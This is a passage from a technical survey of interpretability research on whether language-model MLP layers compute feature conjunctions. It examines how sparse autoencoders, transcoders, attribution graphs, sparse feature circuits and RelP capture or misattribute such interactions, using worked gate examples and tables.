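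These results show that many latents do not need a conjunction on ordinary text, but they do not rule out conjunctions. First, the experiment classified latents by the gap in mean squared error, scaled by layer, with an arbitrary cutoff of 0.001. A latent that activates on only one token in 10,000, with strength 1, has a mean squared error of just 0.0001 even if the linear map always predicts zero, so a rare conjunction could be classified as linear. Second, if the SAE before the MLP already has a latent for "A and B", the output can depend linearly on that latent, whether an earlier layer computed the conjunction or the SAE's sparsity penalty created it.

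In case studies of one- and two-layer GELU models, the researchers traced individual latents back through the MLP by taking each latent's derivative with respect to the MLP's input. Several latents responded to a particular token in a particular context. For example, one was active mainly on "is" in religious or political text. The token's own embedding supplied the "is", and an attention head supplied context from words such as "soul" and "mythology". The MLP could be computing an AND of these two inputs, but tracing each contribution separately does not distinguish an AND from a sum that has to pass a threshold.

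Another latent was active on "is" after "it", with an activation of 1.90 on ". It is" and only 0.15 on ". It are". This comparison changes only the second word, so it gives two of the four values needed to calculate an interaction term. The other two are the activations on "is" and "are" without "it" before them.

A steering experiment provided clearer evidence of nonlinearity. The researchers took a latent for the "'t" in words like "doesn't" and added to the MLP's input the direction that most increased that latent. The latent's score, before its threshold was applied, rose by 2.9 when the text ended in "testing" but by 6.1 when it ended in "dont". The same change was therefore about twice as effective when the text already partly matched the latent. This interaction between the added direction and the token need not be a conjunction of two features, because the added direction was itself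 a direction for "'t". Neurons that respond disproportionately to larger amounts of that one feature would produce the same result.

### One latent for the pair, or a relation between two

The number of conjunctions a study finds also depends on how its dictionary represents them. If the dictionary has a separate latent for "A and B", researchers can find the conjunction by inspecting latents one at a time. If it has latents only for A and for B, the conjunction has to appear as a relation between them, which an ordinary SAE can't represent because it reconstructs an activation by adding up latents.

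Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add a place for them. Their encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, but the decoder also contains products of two and three latents:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\,c_{ijk}$$

Latents $i$ and $j$ add the vector $b_{ij}$ to the reconstruction only when both are active. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn separately, so the pairs share a small set of directions. In the researchers' experience, 64 directions were usually enough.

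Koromilas and colleagues' main example is the word "Starbucks" in a text about coffee beer. PolySAE represents it with a latent for "star", a latent for "coffee" and a product of the two, while an ordinary SAE uses a latent whose other top words are "Apple" and "Google". To test whether the products merely reflect which latents appear together, the researchers compared the strength of each interaction in GPT-2 small with how often the two latents were active on the same token. The correlation was 0.06, whereas the covariance between an ordinary SAE's latent activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the latents occurred together.

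The low correlation shows that the products do not copy co-occurrence counts, but it is weak evidence that they are meaningful, since random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. The 0.82 is not closely comparable with the 0.06, because the 0.82 is for covariance, which itself measures how activations vary together, while the 0.06 is for learned weights. A rating exercise provides stronger evidence. GPT-4o-mini judged whether 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the combined meaning of their two latents, and scored 12% of them above 0.9 out of 1. The paper does not report what share of randomly paired latents would score as highly.

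The reconstruction errors give less support. If activations contained many products that sums of latents could not capture, a decoder with products should reconstruct the activations more accurately. In the paper's 12 combinations of language model and SAE type, the reported error was lower with products in three, equal in two and higher in seven. The products did change what the latents represented, since single PolySAE latents classified texts about 8% better on average. Training may have shifted context-dependent variation into the products and left individual latents with cleaner meanings.

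Even an accurate product in a decoder would not show that an MLP computes a conjunction. PolySAE reads the residual stream at one layer and reconstructs the same vector, so it describes how features are stored there but not which layer combined them. In the Starbucks example, the model might retrieve a single direction for the company from the word itself, without combining features for "star" and "coffee". If that direction overlaps with the directions for "star" and "coffee", the encoder would activate both latents, and the product term would correct their sum.

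The paper's steering experiment does not settle this. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's residual stream and checked whether the model became more likely to produce a word for their combination. For example, adding "Canada" and "oil" led it to name the Keystone XL pipeline. Steering raised the target word's rank in 230 of 324 tests and lowered it in three. But the added vector was $a_i + a_j$, without $b_{ij}$, so the experiment tested the ordinary latent directions and not the learned interactions. If the combination does arise from these two directions, later layers must produce it.

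A version of PolySAE trained like a transcoder, with latents for an MLP's input and products of those latents that predict its output, would test more directly whether the MLP computes conjunctions. The bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues have exactly this form, so their negation latent is better evidence of computation than the Starbucks example, even though it comes from a much smaller model.

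### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder latents resemble individual neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and counted a latent as a match if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. If models computed most conjunctions in superposition, each would be spread over many neurons, and the latents would not resemble individual neurons.

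These matches were rare in early layers but accounted for about half of all latent activations in late layers. In late layers of the Gemma models, the share of latents that matched a neuron rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The matching latents' share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. On average, matching latents were active more than ten times as often as other latents. A matching latent was typically active in a subset of the contexts where its neuron was active, about a third as often as the neuron.

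A latent that matches one neuron can still represent a conjunction. The neurons in all of these models are gated, with a gate vector $g$ and a linear vector $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when the activation is large and the linear reading is positive, the neuron responds most to the direction $u + g$, so they use it as the neuron's input direction. If $g$ reads feature A and $u$ reads feature B, then $u + g$ reads their sum. A transcoder latent that reads this direction and applies a threshold has the same form as the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$.

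The transcoder has then replaced a product with a thresholded sum. With a suitable threshold, the sum detects the conjunction in the same cases as the product if each feature is either on or off, but the two can differ if one feature is unusually strong. We also cannot tell from the latent's weights whether the neuron multiplies two distinct features or two readings of the same one, as in the "double checking" neurons that Gerstner and Schütze described. That information is in the neuron's own two vectors.

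The latents that are not neuron-like are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these latents differed more between training runs, stayed closer to their random starting weights and agreed less with the MLP's derivatives. They also built a simplified model from only the most active neurons, with one trained linear map to correct the output. This model predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to matter little for the original model's predictions.

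The differences between training runs depend on dictionary size. In the smallest transcoder compared, with 32,000 latents, 9,800 latents recurred in a second run, and 78% of those matched a neuron. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, and only 48% of those matched a neuron. Larger dictionaries therefore find thousands of repeatable latents that match no single neuron. These are the study's best candidates for conjunctions spread over many neurons, but recurrence alone does not confirm them. Two transcoders trained on the same text can learn the same phrase just because it is common, whether or not the MLP does anything special with it.

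The difference between latents and neurons was largest for two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them, choosing the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase. For 75.6% of phrases, the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Neurons were still good at separating texts with the phrase from texts without it, with a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The neurons therefore carried information about the pair, although no neuron was dedicated to it.

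A phrase detector is a conjunction of the current word with the previous one, so computation in superposition would produce this pattern, but so would a layer with random weights. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it switches between separate groups of them, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. This suggests that models with enough neurons dedicate some of them to particular phrases, which would be hard to explain if phrase conjunctions were only by-products.

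### Intermediate steps that need no conjunction

Multi-step recall seems a likely place to find conjunctions. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first infer Texas and then name its capital. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 such questions. They built attribution graphs from transcoder latents and had a language model describe and group the latents. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one group represented the intermediate answer, such as Texas. Setting such a group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely.

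This shows that the model represents the intermediate answer and uses it, but not that it computes a conjunction of "Texas" and "capital", because adding their separate contributions is enough to produce the answer. Suppose "Texas" adds 3 to the logit of every Texan city and "capital" adds 3 to the logit of every capital. Austin then gets 6, while Houston and Sacramento get 3 each, so the model answers correctly with an interaction term of zero. In contrast, no assignment of separate contributions solves the last-digit task.

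Automatic descriptions can also miss conjunctions. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to show the structure known from earlier work. The method describes each latent from a handful of texts that activate it, and a few sums do not show that a latent requires a 6 and a 9 in particular positions. The operand plots showed this because they covered every combination of operands.

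### How common conjunctions are, and which ones the model uses

These studies are consistent with the view that much of an MLP's effect on ordinary text is close to additive, while sharp conjunctions appear in tasks that require them. Arithmetic is the clearest example. Detecting particular phrases is a plausible second one, but the evidence that models use the phrase latents is weaker. None of the studies counts conjunctions, and their results do not combine into a single estimate.

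Oskin's model with built-in AND gates drifted toward single features, which also suggests that sharp conjunctions of two features are of limited use in training. This evidence is indirect, because the model may have drifted because those gates are hard to train.

Better estimates will need a way to separate conjunctions that the model uses from those that any nonlinear layer produces. One approach is to compute the interaction term for the layer's whole output vector. For the digits 6 and 9, this takes four prompts:

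$$\Delta = \text{MLP}(36{+}59) - \text{MLP}(36{+}51) - \text{MLP}(32{+}59) + \text{MLP}(32{+}51)$$

Here $\text{MLP}(\cdot)$ is the layer's output at the equals sign. The same combination of the layer's inputs should be close to zero. If it isn't, an earlier layer has already combined the digits. Changing a digit also changes the size of the sum, so averaging over many such sets of prompts would help isolate the effect of the last digits.

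A layer with random weights also gives a nonzero $\Delta$ for almost every pair of features it reads, so a nonzero $\Delta$ does not show that the model uses the conjunction. A more informative test is to subtract $\Delta$ from the layer's output on 36+59 and run the rest of the model, which removes the interaction but keeps the additive effects of both digits. If the model then gets the last digit wrong but the rough size of the sum right, later layers depend on the conjunction. Subtracting a vector of the same length, taken from an unrelated pair of features, would control for the damage that any change of that size might cause. Unlike suppressing a pair latent, this test uses the output of the model's own neurons, so it does not depend on a transcoder.

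Comparing useful pairs of features with useless ones would also help. Random weights would not be expected to favor "6 and 9" over an equally frequent but useless pair, such as a last digit and the topic of an earlier paragraph. If a trained layer produces much larger interactions for the useful pairs, and does so again when researchers retrain the model from a different random start, training has probably shaped those interactions. The same measurements on a copy of the layer with shuffled weights would show how much interaction to expect by chance.

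## What linear attribution reports when it meets an AND

Measuring an interaction term takes four runs of the model for every pair of features, and a single prompt can activate thousands of latents. Circuit-tracing methods instead estimate the effect of every latent from derivatives. Sparse feature circuits use derivatives with respect to SAE latents inside the original model. Attribution graphs first replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which moves the nonlinearity, so the two methods get conjunctions wrong in different ways.

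### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, attach SAEs to a language model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. At each site they rewrite the activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. Keeping the error term leaves the model's computation unchanged. Each latent and each error term becomes a node in the circuit. If no latent represents a conjunction, the conjunction's effect can still pass through an error node, but the circuit leaves that node uninterpreted.

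The researchers usually compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a quantity $m$ to explain, for example the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in $m$ when they replace the node's value on the first prompt with its value on the second, or with zero if there is only one prompt.

Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the slope of $m$ on the first prompt by the change in the node's value. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it replaces that single slope with the average of the slopes at several points between the old and new values (Marks and colleagues use ten).

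They keep the nodes whose average estimated effect is large enough, then score the edges between them. The score of an edge from node $u$ to a later node $d$ is the change in $u$ times the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$ times the slope of $m$ with respect to $d$. When computing the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$, they hold all nodes between $u$ and $d$ constant, so the score includes only the direct effect of $u$ on $d$.

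Attribution patching agreed well with measured effects for most nodes, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate for those nodes, so the researchers used it to score nodes. Their edge formula still uses slopes taken on the original prompt.

These slopes include effects that pass through attention weights. Marks and colleagues block derivatives at the SAE error terms, with a correction that restores exact derivatives for earlier nodes. When they score an edge, they also block derivatives at the intermediate nodes. They describe no step that holds attention weights fixed, so a latent's estimated effect includes any influence it has on which positions a head attends to. However, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one position, slopes through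 its attention weights tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier node.

The resulting circuits are small. On subject-verb agreement, 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's when every other node was set to its average value.

One of the published circuits, which continues numbered sequences such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3", contains a natural candidate for a conjunction. Some latents promote the successor of many numbers and letters, while others respond to a specific number in a repeated context. Both kinds feed latents in layer 5, including one that promotes "4" after "3" in such lists. The circuit diagram would show the same two arrows whether that latent requires both inputs or just adds them.

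### Three gates with both inputs present

A small example shows what the scores on those arrows mean. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two latents, both equal to 1 on the prompt, and let the output be one of the following:

$$\text{AND} = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$
$$\text{OR} = a+b-\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$
$$\text{Sum} = 0.5a+0.5b$$

All three outputs are 1 when both latents are present and 0 when both are absent. They differ only when exactly one latent is present.

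| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with one latent present | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slopes for $a$, $b$ with both present | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Slopes for $a$, $b$ with both absent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, both moved together from 0 to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Loss from removing both, as predicted by slopes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

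Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for all three gates. The method averages the slope for each latent along the straight path on which $a$ and $b$ both equal $t$, with $t$ rising from 0 to 1. The AND has slope 0 on the first half of the path and slope 1 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The OR has slope 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, which also averages 0.5. The path never reaches the two cases that distinguish the gates, in which one latent is present without the other.

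The scores also add up to the total change of 1 for every gate, so this standard check on integrated gradients doesn't reveal a problem here. With ten evenly spaced points, as in Marks and colleagues' formula, the scores would be 0.4 for the AND and 0.6 for the OR. The difference is a rounding error that shrinks as the number of points grows.

Integrated gradients gives different results if only one latent moves. With $b$ held at 1, the AND reduces to $a$ and the OR to the constant 1. The average slope for either latent, moved alone, is 1 for the AND, 0 for the OR, and 0.5 for the sum. These slopes equal the true effects of removing that latent alone, because averaging the slope of one variable over its whole range recovers the exact change.

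Both versions of integrated gradients are in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the method with one node moving at a time. Marks and colleagues process nodes in parallel when none of them depends on another, and report that the amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, not with the number of latents. This implies that latents of the same SAE move together. Two inputs to an AND would then receive 0.5 each if they belong to the same SAE, but 1 each if they belong to SAEs at different depths. A reader who compares scores across a circuit needs to know which case applies.

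Attribution patching, which uses slopes at the prompt itself, has a different problem. When both latents are present, it predicts that removing both lowers the AND's output by 2, but the true drop is 1. For the OR, it predicts no drop. When both latents are absent, it predicts that adding both has no effect on the AND, but the output rises from 0 to 1.

Its predictions for removing a single latent are exact for all three gates. Removing $a$ lowers the AND by 1, the OR by 0 and the sum by 0.5, matching the slopes at the prompt. The usual test of a circuit's scores compares them with the measured effects of changing one node at a time. The scores for all three gates would pass that test, including those for the two gates where the prediction for removing both latents is wrong by 1.

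The slopes at the prompt differ between the gates in this example, but they cannot identify a gate in general. A plain sum $a + b$ also has slopes of 1 and 1. Unlike the AND, it loses 2 when both latents disappear, but a slope at one point does not measure that loss.

The same mismatch can appear inside a circuit. Suppose a later SAE latent $d$ equals the AND, and the quantity $m$ rises by 1 for each unit of $d$. Removing $d$ lowers $m$ by 1, but the two edges into $d$ score 1 each and add up to 2. If $d$ equals the OR, both edges score 0, so filtering out low-scoring edges would leave an important node with no apparent inputs. Edges that add up to much more or much less than their node's own effect are therefore a sign of a nonlinear step, but not necessarily a conjunction, because a threshold on a single input produces the same excess.

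### Moving the nonlinearity into the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues designed attribution graphs so that direct effects between latents are linear. For a given prompt, they replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus the remaining error, so that every activation matches its value in the original model. They also hold the attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt. This leaves the thresholds of the transcoder latents as the only nonlinear steps.

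The graph has nodes for active latents, token embeddings, transcoder errors and the most likely next tokens. As in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, an edge between two latents is the earlier latent's activation times a weight. Here the weight is the sum over all linear routes from the earlier latent's output directions to the later latent's input direction, through the residual stream and through attention heads with their attention patterns frozen. A latent's pre-activation is the sum of the edges into it, plus its bias if it has one.

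This design avoids the overestimate that slopes gave for the AND. Suppose a transcoder latent computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, with both inputs at 1. The graph has an edge of 1 from each input, and the bias contributes −1, so the pre-activation is 1. Removing both inputs lowers the pre-activation by 2, to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation correctly falls by 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that linearity strictly applies to the pre-activation. Anyone predicting an activation from the edges has to apply the threshold afterward.

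On the prompt itself, the edges into an active AND latent therefore account exactly for its pre-activation. But they describe the transcoder, and the MLP's own neurons may respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the researchers suspect that the frozen scaling of the residual stream is one reason the effect sizes diverge.

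The OR shows how much a graph depends on the way a transcoder implements a function. One implementation uses a latent $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ that raises the output and a latent $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ that lowers it. When both inputs are present, the latents activate at 2 and 1. In the graph, each input feeds both latents, contributing +1 through the first and −1 through the second, so its contributions cancel.

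The same function also equals $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. Here a constant supplies the 1, and a single latent lowers the output when both inputs are absent. When both are present, that latent is inactive, so the graph shows an output of 1 with no connection to $a$ or $b$. Two transcoders that agree on every input can therefore produce different graphs, one with canceling paths and one with no paths.

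### What the edges leave out

The edges into a latent do not include its threshold, which determines which gate the latent computes. For example, a JumpReLU latent that receives 3 from a first input, 3 from a second and 1 from everything else has a pre-activation of 7. The table gives its activation and the interaction term $I$ for three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Both inputs | One input | Neither | $I$ |
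|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The latent with the lowest threshold adds its inputs. For the latent with the middle threshold, the inputs are slightly redundant, and for the one with the highest threshold, they form a conjunction. On a prompt with both inputs present, all three latents have the same activation and incoming edges, so their graphs are identical.

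Pruning does not recover the difference. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and cut the explained share of behavior by 20%. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The two main inputs in the table would each get 43% of the latent's influence, whatever the latent's threshold.

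In an acronym example from the same study, an 18-layer model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, latents for "Digital" and latents for "Analytics" both have edges to latents that promote an acronym beginning with "DA". Suppressing either group of word latents lowered the activation of the "DA" latents. This confirms that both groups influence the "DA" latents, but the activation would fall whether the "DA" latents required both words or added their contributions.

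A latent's threshold is easy to look up because it is one of the transcoder's parameters. If $h$ is a latent's pre-activation and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two of its incoming edges, the latent needs both inputs when $h - e_1$ and $h - e_2$ are both below the threshold. Printing each threshold next to its node would let readers make this check. The check accounts only for each input's direct effect on the latent, but removing an input can also change other latents that feed into it.

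Inactive latents are a bigger obstacle, because a graph contains only latents that are active on its prompt. A conjunction that is missing one of its inputs therefore does not appear. The graph for "36+51" would show a latent for numbers ending in 6, but it would not show that a 9 in the second number would have activated another latent.

The same happens when one feature suppresses another. Ameisen and colleagues describe latents that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline a question. Other latents suppress these when the question concerns a well-known person. On a question about Michael Jordan, the declining latents are inactive, so the graph omits them and the suppression that explains why the model answers. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining latents active on either. They also suggest searching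 for latents that a single ablation would activate. For conjunctions, the equivalent search would add a feature instead of removing one.

Sparse feature circuits handle this case somewhat better when they use two prompts. A latent that is inactive on the first prompt but active on the second can still get a node, because its value changes and $m$ has a nonzero slope with respect to it. However, the edge formula sets its incoming edges to zero, because the latent's own ReLU is in its flat region on the first prompt.

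Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) distinguish more generally between attribution graphs and computational graphs. A computational graph contains the functions that turn inputs into outputs, so anyone who has it can run it. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that relates them, so the graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. The three thresholds in the table are a simple example, since the same set of edges is compatible with three functions.

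Bushnaq and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their own graphs, whose nodes are parts of weight matrices instead of transcoder latents. They still consider such graphs useful as a basic picture of information flow. A transcoder with all its weights and thresholds contains functions that can be run, so the criticism applies more to the graph drawn from it than to the transcoder itself. However, those functions may not match the model's.

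### When the set of active latents changes

Using a graph to predict the effect of an intervention usually means also assuming that the same latents stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how often this holds, using pairs of SAEs on neighboring layers of small Pythia models. Li scaled or removed one latent in the earlier SAE, ran the next layer of the model, and recorded how the activations of the later SAE's latents changed.

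Five of the pairs were publicly available TopK SAEs, most of which kept 16 of 32,768 latents active at each position. Setting one earlier latent to zero changed the set of active later latents in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that became active or inactive accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. A weaker intervention, scaling a latent to 0.9 of its value, changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

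Small changes have large effects because TopK activations jump. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have pre-activations of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.7. An intervention lowers the second to 0.6 and raises the third to 0.8.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Activation after | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Prediction with the active set fixed | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prediction after selecting again | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

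The pre-activations changed by only 0.2 and 0.1, but two activations changed by 0.8. A graph that keeps the original active set omits the third latent and predicts that the second remains active.

Li's proposed correction, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives as a standard attribution graph. It adds the predicted change to the pre-activation of every later latent, including inactive ones, then reapplies the TopK rule. The standard graph adds these changes only to latents that were active before the intervention and leaves all others at zero. A latent's margin is the distance its pre-activation has to move for the latent to enter or leave the active set.

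Li measured each prediction's error relative to the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change scores 1. When one latent was set to zero on the main pair of SAEs, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. When the latent was only scaled to 0.9, the errors were 0.017 and 0.010. The standard graph is therefore accurate for small changes but not for the complete removals that researchers usually care about.

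Tracking inactive latents is not enough. The graph also has to select the active latents again after the intervention, because under TopK whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others. In a control, Li let inactive latents enter but compared each one with the cutoff from before the intervention. With three intervention strengths combined, this control had a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

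The improvement has limited practical use, because rerunning the layer gives the exact answer and was faster in most of Li's timings. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 3.5 times as long as exact computation on a graphics processor. The margin graph is mainly useful for measuring how much of a graph's error comes from the fixed active set.

The corrected activations also predicted the model's behavior less accurately. On one subject-verb agreement task, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the verb logits with the true change. The mean error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

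Li traces this to the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction loses one direction and gains another. On the TopK pairs, the contribution from entering and leaving latents typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's actual activation vector. In the real model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error, so the excess remained. The result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but the explanation suggests that many of the jumps reflect how the SAE describes the activation vector rather than a comparable change in the vector itself.

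### TopK effects and conjunctions in the model

A sixth pair of SAEs in Li's study used ReLU instead of TopK, on the same model and layers as one of the TopK pairs. Removing one latent still moved some other latent across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero, so crossing the threshold changes little. The standard graph's median error was 0.075 for the ReLU pair, compared with 0.794 for the TopK pair. Most of the standard graph's error on TopK SAEs therefore comes from the TopK rule, not from the language model.

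The TopK rule can make an additive response look like a conjunction. Suppose $k = 1$ and each of two features, when present, adds 0.5 to latent P's pre-activation. P's only competitor, latent Q, has a constant pre-activation of 0.8.

| Features present | Pre-activation of P | Activation of P under TopK | Activation of P under ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
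| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Latent P's pre-activation is additive, and so is its activation under ReLU, but under TopK P looks like a perfect AND. If P belongs to an SAE, the conjunction exists only in the SAE's description, and the model has not combined the two features.

We can separate the two cases using the SAE's pre-activations. Each is a weighted sum of the entries of the model's activation vector, plus a constant, so it cannot contain an interaction that the vector lacks. If a latent's activation has a nonzero interaction term but its pre-activation does not, the interaction comes from the SAE's selection rule. If the pre-activation has a nonzero interaction term, an earlier step in the model has combined the features.

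This test does not transfer directly to transcoders, because a transcoder latent's threshold is meant to stand in for the nonlinearity of the MLP's neurons. An interaction that appears only at that threshold could accurately reflect what the layer does, and checking this requires the MLP's real output.

The JumpReLU latents that Ameisen and colleagues use also jump when they become active, but they do not compete with one another. Li's pairs all used TopK or ReLU, so the study does not measure how much holding the set of active latents fixed distorts the graphs of JumpReLU transcoders.

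The margin graph would make no errors if the model's layer responded in exact proportion to each intervention, so its remaining error measures how far the layer departs from proportionality. In Li's results, that error was small when one latent was removed. This doesn't show that the layer computes few conjunctions, because removing one input from an AND with both inputs at full strength changes the output linearly. The output of $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ falls in proportion to $a$ as long as $b$ stays at 1, and the nonlinearity appears only when both inputs decrease.

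Predictions got worse when Li removed several latents together. On a set of SAEs trained for the study, the margin graph's median error was 0.050 for single latents, 0.287 for two and 0.458 for sixteen. Conjunctions would produce this pattern, but so would any smooth curve in the layer's response, because larger changes move the input farther from the point where the slopes apply.

Integrated gradients was much more accurate on these groups. Averaging slopes along the path that removes the whole group, then reapplying the TopK rule at the end, gave a median error of at most 0.0043 for every group size on the same SAEs. This fits the three-gate example, in which integrated gradients gets the joint effect right for every gate. An accurate estimate for a group does not show how its members share the effect, and each new group needs its own derivatives.

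### Splitting the effect of a product

SAEs and transcoders both introduce errors, so Arora and colleagues went back to neurons. Marks and colleagues had also tried neurons and needed about 1,500 to account for half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and 50,000 for Gemma 2 2B. But their "neurons" included entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations from before this mixing, which made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 100 times smaller.

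They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. Like an attribution graph, RelP holds attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream fixed while it computes derivatives. But it keeps the original neurons, so it needs rules for their nonlinearities. Llama's gated neurons have the activation $\text{Swish}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the gate reading and $u$ is the linear reading.

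Swish is $g$ times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $g$. RelP treats this factor as a constant, which leaves a product of two readings. A "half rule" then divides the derivative with respect to each reading by two. Without it, each reading's score would equal the whole product, so the two scores would add up to twice the output.

Suppose $g$ reads one feature, $u$ reads another, and both readings equal 1. The neuron then computes an AND of the two features and outputs 0.73.

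| | Score of $g$ | Score of $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slopes | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| RelP | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Removing either feature, or both, eliminates the full 0.73. RelP's scores therefore add up to the correct joint effect, but each score is half the effect of removing that feature alone. Ordinary slopes are closer to the single-removal effects, but their sum is more than twice the joint effect. No pair of additive scores could match both the single and joint effects, because the single effects add up to 1.46 and the joint effect is 0.73.

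RelP preserves the total by treating the AND as a sum of equal shares. A neuron that added 0.37 for each feature would get the same scores. In this respect, the half rule resembles integrated gradients with both inputs moving together, which also assigned 0.5 to each input for every gate.

RelP nevertheless found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. It needed one backward pass, where integrated gradients used ten, and gave better results in almost every comparison. Arora and colleagues evaluated all circuits on the original model, so RelP's simplifications affected only which neurons they chose.

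Faithfulness in this test is the share of the model's performance that remains when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value. Completeness is the share that remains when they do this to the circuit itself, so a good circuit scores near 1 on the first and near 0 on the second. Both measures involve changing many neurons at once, which might seem to make them sensitive to conjunctions. For the three gates, with removed inputs set to zero, the scores are:

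| Circuit contains | Measure | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | Faithfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs | Completeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | Faithfulness | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only $a$ | Completeness | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A circuit that contains both inputs gets perfect scores whichever gate connects them. The scores differ between gates only when the circuit leaves out one input, and a successful search includes both. A circuit of 200 neurons can therefore account for nearly all of a model's performance without showing which neurons matter only in combination.

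## What holding attention fixed leaves out

RelP and attribution graphs both hold attention weights fixed when computing effects. This makes each attention head linear, but it omits a way that a model can combine features outside the MLP layers. A head multiplies a value by an attention weight, which depends on products of features at two positions.

### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

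The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ starts as a score, the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Suppose the residual stream at $i$ contains features with strengths $f_k$, the stream at $j$ contains features with strengths $g_l$, and the feature directions are $d_k$ and $d_l$. Leaving out biases, a constant scaling factor and any adjustment for position, the score is

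$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = \sum_{k,l} f_k\, g_l\,(W_Q d_k)\cdot(W_K d_l)$$

Each term is zero unless both of its features are present, and its coefficient depends only on the model's weights. The score therefore has the same form as the output of a bilinear layer, except that the two features in a product can belong to different tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

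$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

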